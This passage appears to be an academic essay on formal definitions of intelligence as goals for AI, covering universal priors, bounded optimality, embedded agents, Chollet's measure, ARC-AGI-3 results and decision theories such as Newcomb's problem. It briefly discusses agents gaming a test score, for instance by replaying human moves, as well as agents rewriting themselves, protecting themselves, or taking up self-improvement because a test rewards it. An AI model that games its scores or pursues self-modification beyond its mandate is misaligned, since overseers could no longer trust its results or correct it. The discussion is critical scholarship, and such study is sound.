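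The weights can also give the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Leike and Hutter construct an *indifference prior* for an agent that lives for *m* rounds and has two possible actions. Every program on their machine starts with *m* extra bits, one for each round, which determine whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent expects the same observations and rewards whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how its builders told it to break ties.

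Adding exploration helps with some of this. AIXI discounts the future, so it has to start exploiting its beliefs before it has had time to correct them. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. But to achieve this, it must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into an inescapable trap, because the best policy left to it there may be trivial. As a rule for a powerful machine, this standard would fail the requirement that an agent following the definition behave acceptably.

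### Comparing policies without weights

One could avoid the problem by using no weights and asking only that a policy be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal prior it uses, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every other policy is too.

For any policy π and any rival policy that does better somewhere, the proof constructs an environment where the rival does worse. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. The environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes π's action and 0 forever to any other. The rival therefore does not do at least as well as π everywhere. The environment is always computable, even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one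 action. The comparison therefore cannot rule out any behaviour unless the environments are weighted, in which case it depends on the machine.

### Narrowing the choice of machine

Müller's rigged machine looks unnatural, and so do the machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors. One could try to exclude them by requiring short translators in both directions between any acceptable machine and a standard one. This would rule out Müller's machine, with its million-bit translator, and the indifference prior for an agent with a long life, since that translator can take *m* bits. It would be much less effective against the dogmatic prior. The translator for running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only about −log₂ ε bits, or seven bits when ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, which takes many bits if the policy is elaborate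 but very few if it is "always do nothing". Leike and Hutter also object that somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

Another requirement is that an agent that acts at random should get an average score, which means ½ if scores run from 0 to 1, or 0 if they run from −1 to 1. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* shows how to modify any reference machine to achieve this. Every program begins with one of two keywords, and one of them swaps the program's rewards and punishments. Each environment then has a mirror image of the same complexity, so the random agent's gains and losses cancel.

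The requirement fixes one point on the scale but does not determine the rest of the ranking. The paper describes a symmetric machine on which a single environment and its mirror image dominate the score. The environment gives the agent a reward of 0.01 and waits for it to enter a computer program. If the agent does so, the environment subtracts 0.51, runs the program, and gives a reward of 1 if the program ever halts. For some agents, whether the score is positive or negative therefore depends on whether a program halts, which no general procedure can determine. If a designer used this measure to set an agent's goal, the agent would search for programs that halt.

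The paper also suggests that dependence on the machine could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. This is reasonable for an examiner, but a designer who did not know what the agent should pursue would first have to decide that chess mattered.

Müller tried to find the natural machines by mathematics alone, assuming that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. After a universal machine reads its first digit, it treats the rest of its input as another machine would. Feeding in digits one at a time therefore gives a walk from machine to machine, with a coin toss choosing the next digit whenever both 0 and 1 lead to a universal machine. The rigged machine turns into the ordinary one after a single 1, but the ordinary machine turns into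 the rigged one only after a specific run of about a million digits. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was.

The walk never settles into stable shares. Müller shows this by constructing an endless chain of universal machines in which machine number *i* turns into the next one unless the following *i* digits are all 0. The probability of continuing is ½ at the first machine, ¾ at the second and ⅞ at the third, and the product of all these probabilities is about 0.289. A walk that enters the chain has at least that chance of never coming back. Stable shares do exist for some restricted sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set.

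Müller doubts that any other method could succeed. One person might describe the particles in a box of gas with a string of digits that lists the positions first, while another might list the velocities first. Both encodings are legitimate, but the same state of the gas can have a different complexity in each. A mathematical theory of strings doesn't cover what the strings stand for, so it can't provide a reason to prefer either encoding. Müller offers this as a general argument, not as a theorem about every possible method. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still looks for classes of machines with properties that help prediction, and concludes that no such class could allow arbitrary weights.

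People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point", a choice that people converge on because they expect others to make it too. Everyone could still write programs in a favourite language and add an interpreter for it. This is a sensible convention for prediction. But if an agent took its goals from the measure, the choice of machine would determine what the agent did, and people would have a reason to argue about the machine as they now argue about values. They might even build their values into it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) mentions an earlier proposal by Peter Sunehag and Hutter to construct better reference machines by making programs of high utility short.

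### A test on one machine

Legg and Veness investigated how much the problem matters for ordinary agents and an ordinary machine, using a test they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They based their reference machine on BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth that writes a random symbol so that environments could involve chance. Any string of these symbols with balanced loops is a working program, so environments are easy to generate. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so the sampling itself applies the weights, and an agent's score is its average reward over the sampled environments.

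In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness stopped and discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also discarded programs that never read input or wrote output. An initial bit reversed the rewards in half the cases, so an agent acting at random scored zero.

Legg and Veness tested most of the agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the ranking was what they had expected. The random agent came last, below an agent that ignored its observations and chose whichever action had the best average reward. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to, ranked above these in order of sophistication. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first, but it learned slowly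 and did less well relative to the others in shorter runs. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or swapped the order of reward and observation. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the test and obtained similar scores for the simpler learning agents, but different ones for MC-AIXI.

The test is good evidence that a simple machine, chosen without trying to rig the result, can rank familiar algorithms sensibly. But the variations were all small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point. The test also provides little evidence about an agent that tries to maximise its AIQ. Almost 40 per cent of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that the very shortest programs produced dull environments, while many of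 those with about thirty symbols seemed incomprehensible. An agent with AIQ as its goal would devote itself to environments like these because they are common in BF.

Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex machine could resemble the real world, so that each challenge would come up as often in the test as in life. Such a test would be a better guide to how useful an agent is, but the designer would still have to choose the rewards.

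### Letting environments vote

Even if researchers agreed on a machine, they would still need to explain why simple environments should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. Alexander replaces numerical scores with an election in which each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001, because multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a constant changes nothing that matters.

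The election needs a rule for deciding which groups of voters win. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in the theory of voting, shows that with finitely many voters and at least three options, any rule that meets some modest conditions makes one voter a dictator. Here a dictator would be a single environment that settled every comparison. With infinitely many voters there are other solutions, known as free ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a list of winning groups such that

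- the empty group does not win;
- adding voters to a winning group leaves it winning;
- the voters who belong to both of two winning groups also form a winning group;
- for every group, either it or everyone outside it wins.

The ultrafilter is free if no single voter is a winning group.

These conditions give consistent rankings. If agent A beats B in one winning group of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment that belongs to both groups, and those environments also form a winning group. Alexander also proves a result about teams that act as A if their first observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. If A is more intelligent than A′, and B than B′, then the team of A and B is more intelligent than the team of A′ and B′. This result is weaker than it sounds, because either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning group, so the team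 always ties with one of its members and the other doesn't affect its ranking.

Free ultrafilters exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can give an explicit example. An agent told to become more intelligent in this sense could not, in general, tell whether a change had made it more intelligent. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents in opposite orders, so choosing an ultrafilter replaces choosing a machine. Since no single voter wins, the conditions imply that no finite group wins either. An agent could therefore fail in every environment it encountered and still rank above one that succeeded in all of them, if it did better in a winning group of other environments.

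### Removing the interpreter

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, attributes the problem to the separation of software from hardware. Let *f*₁ be the agent's program, *f*₂ the machine that interprets it, and *f*₃ the world in which it acts. Success depends on *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so calling *f*₁ intelligent by itself leaves out the interpreter. Bennett compares this to Descartes' theory that the mind is separate from the body, and proposes *f*₂(*f*₃(*f*₁)) instead. Here the agent is part of the world, and the only interpreter is the laws of nature, which are the same for every agent.

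Bennett also replaces simplicity with *weakness*. An agent has a finite vocabulary of facts that its sensors, memory and other parts can express. A task consists of some inputs and the outputs that count as correct, and a policy is a rule that restricts the outputs. A policy's weakness is the number of statements in the vocabulary that contain it, so a weaker policy commits the agent to less. Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest policy that fits the known examples has the best chance of also fitting a larger task.

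Bennett (2022) tested this on binary arithmetic in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*. Each of the sixteen correct strings for an operation had eight bits, four of input and four of output. A program found the weakest rule and the shortest rule from a sample of these strings, then checked whether each could recover all sixteen. With fourteen examples of addition, the weakest rule succeeded in 68 per cent of trials and the shortest in 24 per cent. The figures for multiplication were 46 and 21 per cent. With only six examples, neither rule succeeded in more than 11 per cent of trials. These results are encouraging for weakness as a principle of learning, although the tasks were tiny.

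The vocabulary now has much the same role as the reference machine. A vocabulary that distinguishes many colours contains many tasks that depend on colour, so treating all tasks as equally likely gives colour more influence. Bennett accepts that a vocabulary limits intelligence and can favour some goals. The proposed upper bound on intelligence avoids this by letting the vocabulary vary, up to one that contains every possible fact, but no physical system could have a vocabulary that large.

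The goal also comes from outside. Bennett includes the set of correct outputs in the definition of a task and calls the division between correct and incorrect arbitrary. In the 2022 paper, the agent's preferences come from urges such as hunger and pleasure, which Bennett assumes the agent has because it has a body. Evolution gave animals such urges, but the designer of a machine would have to decide which ones to build in.

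## Allowing for limited computation and experience

Orseau and Ring observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent built to do whatever AIXI would do next would compute forever and never take an action.

A computable ideal can fail in much the same way. A chess program could in principle follow every line of play to the end of the game and then choose the best move. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian say that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They call it calculatively rational because it eventually returns the move that was right when it started computing, though in a tournament it would lose on time. In 1995 they proposed a different standard, bounded optimality, which a program meets if it is the best one that a given machine can run.

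### The best program for a given machine

In its mathematical definition, a policy gives an action as soon as an observation arrives. But a program has to run on a machine, which can execute only a limited number of instructions before the next observation. Together, a program *l* and a machine *M* produce a policy, Agent(*l*, *M*), that often does nothing because the program is still running. Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible if some program on *M* produces it. Far fewer policies are feasible than computable, since a computable policy only needs a program that eventually computes each action, however long it takes.

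The designer supplies a set of environments, a probability *p*(*E*) for each environment *E*, and a utility function *U* that scores the resulting history of the world. The value of a policy π is its expected utility:

*V*(π) = Σ *p*(*E*) · *U*(the history that π produces in *E*)

A perfectly rational agent has the policy with the highest value among all policies, feasible or not. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

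*l*ₒₚₜ = arg max *V*(Agent(*l*, *M*)), over every program *l* that runs on *M*

Some program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

Limits on computation can also change what counts as rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a fixed number of rounds and can reason without limit, betrayal is the only stable strategy. Neyman's theorem, which Russell and Subramanian cite as a result about bounded optimality, shows that players with limited memory can settle into something close to cooperation. A designer who treated real agents as imperfect versions of unlimited ones would wrongly conclude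 that betrayal is their only stable strategy too.

### Rough answers in time

Suppose a machine has three programs for the same decision. The first two columns of figures come from an example in Russell and Subramanian's paper, where quality means the expected utility of a program's answer. The other columns give each program's expected score under three ways of valuing time, where giving no answer scores 0.

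| Program | Quality | Running time | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds | No deadline, each second costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | **0.5** | **0.25** | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0 | 0.21 | **0.35** |

The slow program is the most accurate, but it takes seven seconds, so it is worthless with a six-second deadline and even the quick program is better. The medium program is best in that case. It is also best when the deadline is uncertain, because the slow program then finishes in time in only 30 per cent of cases. The slow program is best if delay reduces an answer's value only slightly. It would also be best with the six-second deadline on a machine twice as fast, where it would take 3.5 seconds. The best program therefore depends on the hardware and on how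 much delay matters to the user.

Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. It could use forty neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. When letters came about every ten seconds, the best sequence of networks scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network on the same hardware. The designer had to assign a value to each outcome: 1 for the right bin, 0 for the wrong one, and some other value for the reject bin.

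### Reasoning about how long to reason

An agent could work out for itself how long to think. The statistician I. J. Good suggested maximising expected utility after accounting for the utility lost by deliberating. For every decision, the agent would look for the best combination of computation and action, which Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality.

Searching for that combination also takes time. Suppose the agent has six seconds and spends two of them comparing the three programs. The medium program no longer fits in the remaining four seconds, so the agent gets 0.2 instead of 0.5. It should first have considered whether the comparison was worth making, but that also takes time, and so does deciding whether to consider it.

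*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses this regress and a related puzzle, in which a limited agent deliberates well, acts irrationally, and sometimes still seems rational in doing so. One familiar response is to weaken the norms of rationality. Another is to judge behaviour by the deliberation that produced it. Bounded optimality is close to this second response, because it evaluates an action only through the program that produced it. For example, the best chess program for a small computer may blunder in a position where a few extra instructions would have found the right move, if those instructions would slow it down everywhere else.

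Bounded optimality stops the regress by having the designer choose the program before the agent starts running. But the designer's time is limited too, and nobody can search through 2^67,108,864 programs. For simple kinds of program, Russell and Subramanian give methods that find the best one. They also show that small errors in parts learned from experience cause only a small error in the finished program. If each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best of its kind and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the finished program very probably falls short of the best by no more than 0.04. No such method exists for programs in general, so a machine told to run the best program for its hardware would usually have no way to find it, even though the standard is exact and some program meets it.

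The strict standard also applies to one machine at a time, so a small upgrade may change which program meets it. Russell and Subramanian define a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program qualifies if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. They then construct a program that qualifies whatever the deadline. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. In the example, it runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, then the quick program twice, then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, the quick answer is ready after half a second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, the sequence therefore has an answer at least as good as any of the three programs would have on the old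 machine.

This means the designer doesn't need to know the deadline. The proof assumes that all the utility functions rank the agent's actions in the same order and differ only in how they treat time. The designer still has to supply that ranking, along with the machine, the environments and their probabilities. Russell and Subramanian say explicitly that the utility function comes from outside both the agent and its environment and defines the problem the designer has to solve.

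### When the environment runs the agent

Bounded optimality treats the machine *M* as limited, but assumes that it keeps running the program correctly whatever happens in the environment. Real computers overheat, lose power and receive software updates, and an agent that ignores this may take large risks with its own hardware.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the protection in stages. They first combined Legg and Hutter's measure with bounded optimality. This gives a program with fixed limits on time and memory. In each round it outputs an action and the program to run in the next round, so it can rewrite itself. Next they moved the program and its memory into the environment. The agent then only proposes its next program, and the environment returns the one that will run, which may be the proposal, an improved version installed by engineers, or a damaged copy. Finally, they let the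 environment do the computing as well. The definition then needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

Actions and observations drop out too, since both are just changes to the part of the world that contains the agent. If *h* is the sequence of states of that part so far and π is its next state, the value of *h* is

*V*(*h*) = Σ ρ(π | *h*) · [γ · *u*(*h*, π) + *V*(*h*, π)], summed over every possible π

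Here ρ gives the probability of each next state, *u* is the utility function, and γ is the weight given to utility at that step. The most intelligent agent is the initial program with the highest value among those up to a certain length. The formula needs this limit because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long. After the first step, the agent can grow as large as the environment allows.

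Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The initial program is a square of cells, and some pattern inside it is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at every step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart, so a good initial square might have to detect and avoid them. The best square could behave very intelligently without containing any representation of the utility function.

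They also mention a different utility function, the number of living cells on the whole grid. With this function, the same equation selects a square that spreads life as widely as possible, even if the heart dies. A machine whose goal came from the definition of space-time embedded intelligence would therefore protect or sacrifice itself depending on the utility function, which the definition does not specify.

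The definition is more realistic than its predecessors about what can happen to an agent, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can compute the value in general, and Orseau and Ring admit that they have very little insight into ρ, which stands for the universe. They suggest a universal prior adjusted by whatever people know, which brings back the choice of reference machine. No agent can be the best everywhere, even in the long run, because for every agent there is an environment that rewards every program except that agent's. The agent's boundary also becomes uncertain once its cells mix with their surroundings, so someone must decide which part of the world *u* should apply to. Besides *u* and ρ, the designer has to choose the weights over time and the maximum initial length. Because the formula selects a program from outside, it doesn't specify how an embedded agent should reason about its own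 options, which remains a question for decision theory.

### Adaptation with too little knowledge

The mail sorter's program is the best its machine can run, but it learns nothing once installed. Many people would hesitate to call it intelligent. Pei Wang's definition of intelligence, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, excludes it. Under this definition, an intelligent system has a fixed, limited capacity, and must handle tasks that can arrive at any moment and accept tasks and facts that nobody prepared it for. It relies on past experience because it has nothing better, even though the future may be different. The definition also excludes AIXI, which has unlimited resources.

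Wang thus makes scarcity part of the definition of intelligence, whereas Russell and Subramanian treat it as a constraint on an optimum that they can define without it. Wang's definition is therefore a good description of the conditions under which people and real machines think, but it is much less useful as an instruction, because it provides no score and no rule for choosing between two ways of adapting. Chen credits Wang with applying Carnap's criteria to definitions of intelligence, but "adaptation" does poorly on one of them, exactness. It could mean surviving, in which case the definition contains survival as a goal, or getting better at one's tasks, in which case somebody has to set the first tasks and decide what counts as better.

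### Efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, also focuses on learning but gives a formula. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much it practised, and how far the test differs from the practice. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

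The formula compares programs by their Kolmogorov complexity. Take a task, a level of skill that counts as solving it, and the shortest program that reaches this level. Suppose that program is 100 bits long. Three quantities then describe a learner:

- Priors, *P*, are the share of the solution that the system already contains. If a description of the solution needs only 80 bits once the initial system is given, *P* is 0.2.
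- Experience, *E*, is the share that training supplies, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system at each step. If this adds up to 30 bits, *E* is 0.3. Repetition that teaches the system nothing doesn't count.
- Generalisation difficulty, *GD*, is the share still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. If 40 bits are missing, *GD* is 0.4.

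Intelligence over a range of tasks is then

*I* = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ Pr(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

where θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every course of training *C* that brings the system up to that level, weighted by its probability, so an unreliable learner loses marks. In the example, the fraction is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. A second system might reach the same skill with 60 bits built in, 20 bits of experience and 20 bits of difficulty remaining. Its fraction is 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.25. A table that already contains every answer has priors of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so it scores 0, although universal intelligence would rate it as highly as any program with the same behaviour.

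Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter on simplicity. Suppose a learner sees the number −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails if −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more information than summarising the past. The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but whether longer rules are better on average again depends on how one weights the possible futures.

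*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts this efficiency as one sign of intelligence. It also asks which kind of efficiency Chollet means. Chollet's formula measures efficiency in terms of information, but he lists computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives, and these can conflict. For example, a system might need less information to learn a skill if it runs dangerous experiments, but it would then take more risk.

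Chollet presents the formula as one possible definition that depends on the designer's choices. The designer picks the range of tasks, the level of skill that counts as success, and the value ω of each task, which Chollet calls subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high values to tasks that matter to people and none to the rest. He also assumes that the system's goal is to produce skilled programs, and says he does not try to model why it should pursue this goal. Yet he suggests using a computable approximation of the formula as the objective when building intelligent systems. A system built this way would become good at acquiring the skills its designers valued, but the formula does not specify when it should use them.

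### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC tests, which Chollet began in 2019 with puzzles made of coloured grids, are a practical counterpart to his definition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the winning condition by acting. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people completed.

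The score measures how many actions a player needs the first time it plays a game. For each level, the human baseline is divided by the player's action count and the result is squared, with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, because a random player can sometimes complete the first by chance.

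In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. On the adapted setup, the model at its highest setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the test saturated. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's November results for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the separate competition for open-source systems in December with 72.56 per cent.

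The test's designers had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. ARC Prize now finds that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. AI has surpassed people on the test's measure.

Between moves, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. This difference in software raises the same model's score by some thirty points. An earlier experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* found a larger gap on one game, where Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent with software from a team at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0 with or without the software. As with bounded optimality, the score measures a program together with the machinery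 that runs it, and the examiner has to decide how much machinery to allow.

The examiner also decides which resources to count. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count thinking, only moves that affect the game. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while human participants cost about $13 per game attempted. The score also omits the term for priors in Chollet's formula. In 2019 he advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people are born with, and a model trained on an enormous body of text has far more. The designers rely instead on keeping the games new to the model. They had reason to worry about prior exposure, because Google's Gemini 3 had used the right colour code for an earlier ARC test although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The scores are strong evidence that current models can master unfamiliar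 games with very little play, but they do not give the value of Chollet's formula.

### A test as a goal

ARC-AGI-3 lists goal-setting among the abilities it measures, but it tests whether an agent can infer a goal set by someone else rather than find its own. The prompt that every model receives on the official test includes the words "Your goal is to win," and the model has to discover what each game's designer has decided counts as winning. Inferring a hidden goal is a useful ability, but it depends on somebody having set the goal and on the agent having been told to pursue it.

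If a designer made a high score on the test the agent's goal, the easiest way to achieve it might involve no learning. The foundation itself released a program that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human moves. Secret games block this shortcut, though a developer can still train a system on thousands of imitations of the games. Even for an agent that earned its score honestly, the goal would soon stop providing guidance, because the score can't rank policies that all reach 100 per cent, however differently they behave outside the games. Frontier models went from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in about six months.

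A designer could tell the agent to move on to the next test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human ability as a moving target that requires new versions of the test as AI improves, so the agent's goal would depend on what machines still did badly and what the test's authors found interesting. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If ARC Prize chose to test self-improvement, an agent whose goal was to pass the latest test would take it up without anyone having judged that a self-improving agent was good to have.

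## Choosing a rule for rational action

Under most formal definitions of rational action, an agent should maximise expected utility. AIXI does this, and so does a bounded-optimal program within the limits of its machine. People who accept this rule disagree about how the agent should work out what to expect from each action. An action can bring about an outcome, but it can also be a sign of something that was already true. People who often see a doctor are less healthy than average, yet nobody should avoid doctors to be healthy. The right answer is obvious here, but philosophers have argued about other cases for decades.

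### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already studied the player and put the $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted the player would take that box alone. Suppose its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the player makes.

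| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of each outcome *o* given that the agent takes action *a*:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*)

If utility equals money, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential agent takes one. It would make the same choice with any predictor that was right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

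*Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | do(*a*)) · *U*(*o*)

Here do(*a*) means that something outside the model sets the action to *a* without changing anything earlier. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so the player's choice can't change its contents. If *p* is the probability that the box contains $1,000,000, taking it alone has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so a causal agent takes both whatever *p* is.

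*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a computation that may run in several places. It asks what would happen if the agent's decision procedure *D* gave the output *a*:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | do(*D* = *a*)) · *U*(*o*)

If the predictor modelled the player's decision procedure, a different output from that procedure would probably have changed both the prediction and the choice. An agent following functional decision theory therefore takes one box. This agrees with evidential decision theory, but the two theories lead to different choices in other cases.

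### The case for each theory

Causal theorists can appeal to a friend who sees inside the opaque box and wants the player to be richer. Whatever the box contains, this friend will hope that the player takes both boxes. It seems odd to reject advice that the player knows a better-informed friend would give.

The usual reply is that players who take one box end up with $990,000 on average, while players who take both end up with $11,000. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that most players who took both boxes never had a million available to take. This defence is harder to maintain for a machine that can rewrite itself, because causal decision theory would recommend its own replacement. Before the predictor studied it, a causal agent would pay almost $979,000 to become an agent that takes one box, since the change would cause the predictor to put the million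 in the box.

The better average is also the main argument for evidential decision theory. The theory also requires only conditional probabilities, which an agent can estimate from data without a theory of what causes what. Critics object that agents who follow it seek good news instead of good results. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that people who would enjoy smoking should abstain, although abstaining cannot change their genes. Defenders reply that the gene affects the decision through the taste, so people who have already noticed the taste learn nothing more about their genes from smoking and may as well smoke.

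This defence depends on how well agents know their own motives, and it does not cover every case. Suppose a homeowner receives a letter from a blackmailer who predicts people perfectly and never lies. The blackmailer explains that he sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites and the homeowner will not pay him $1,000, or it has no termites and the homeowner will pay. Termites would cost the homeowner $1 million. Paying would show that the house has no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Homeowners who would refuse have termites no more often than those who would pay, and they keep their $1,000.

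An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay the blackmailer but still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The strongest case for the theory is a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who can read people's intentions will take the hitchhiker to town only if the hitchhiker will hand over $1,000 on arrival. Once they are in town, paying neither causes the rescue nor provides evidence for it, so causal and evidential agents would both keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert. A functional agent pays, because the driver's judgement depended on the same procedure the agent uses to decide whether to pay. The driver foresees this too, so the agent survives.

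Critics reply that functional decision theory can recommend a pointless death. Suppose an agent must either take the left box, which contains a visible bomb that will kill it, or pay $100 to take the empty right box. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases planted the bomb because it expected the agent to go right. Under the theory, the agent should still go left, because an agent that goes left will almost never find a bomb there and otherwise saves $100. Defenders accept this result and say that one should judge a decision procedure by everything that depends on it. Critics find it absurd for an agent that can see the bomb to go left.

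The theory also lacks a general method for calculating its formula. A decision procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output is a little like supposing that 7 × 9 is 64. Nobody has worked out in general which other mathematical facts should change along with it.

### When the agent is part of the world

AIXI avoids some of these problems because its mathematics places the agent outside its environment. It can use its model to predict the consequences of each possible action. An embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about, also has to model the computer that runs it. A good enough model implies what the agent will do, so every other option is impossible according to the model.

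Evidential decision theory gives no answer when the agent is certain that it will not do *a*. The probability of *o* given *a* is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of *a*, which in this case is zero divided by zero. Using logical implication instead also fails, because "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. An agent that can prove it will not take an action can therefore prove that the action would lead to any outcome.

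The *five-and-ten problem* illustrates the danger. An agent that knows its own program and the rules can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Its program spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. The difficulty arises with the statement S: "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0".

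1. Suppose there is a proof of S that is short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the five.
3. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the ten.
4. So if S has such a proof, S is true. The agent can establish this by examining its own program.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. A version of the theorem covers proofs of limited length, so with enough time the agent finds a proof of S.
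6. The agent takes the five.

The agent's mistake is to use a true statement about an action it does not take to predict what would happen if it took that action. It makes no logical error, and every statement it proved is true. Bounded optimality avoids this problem only because a designer outside the agent chooses the program.

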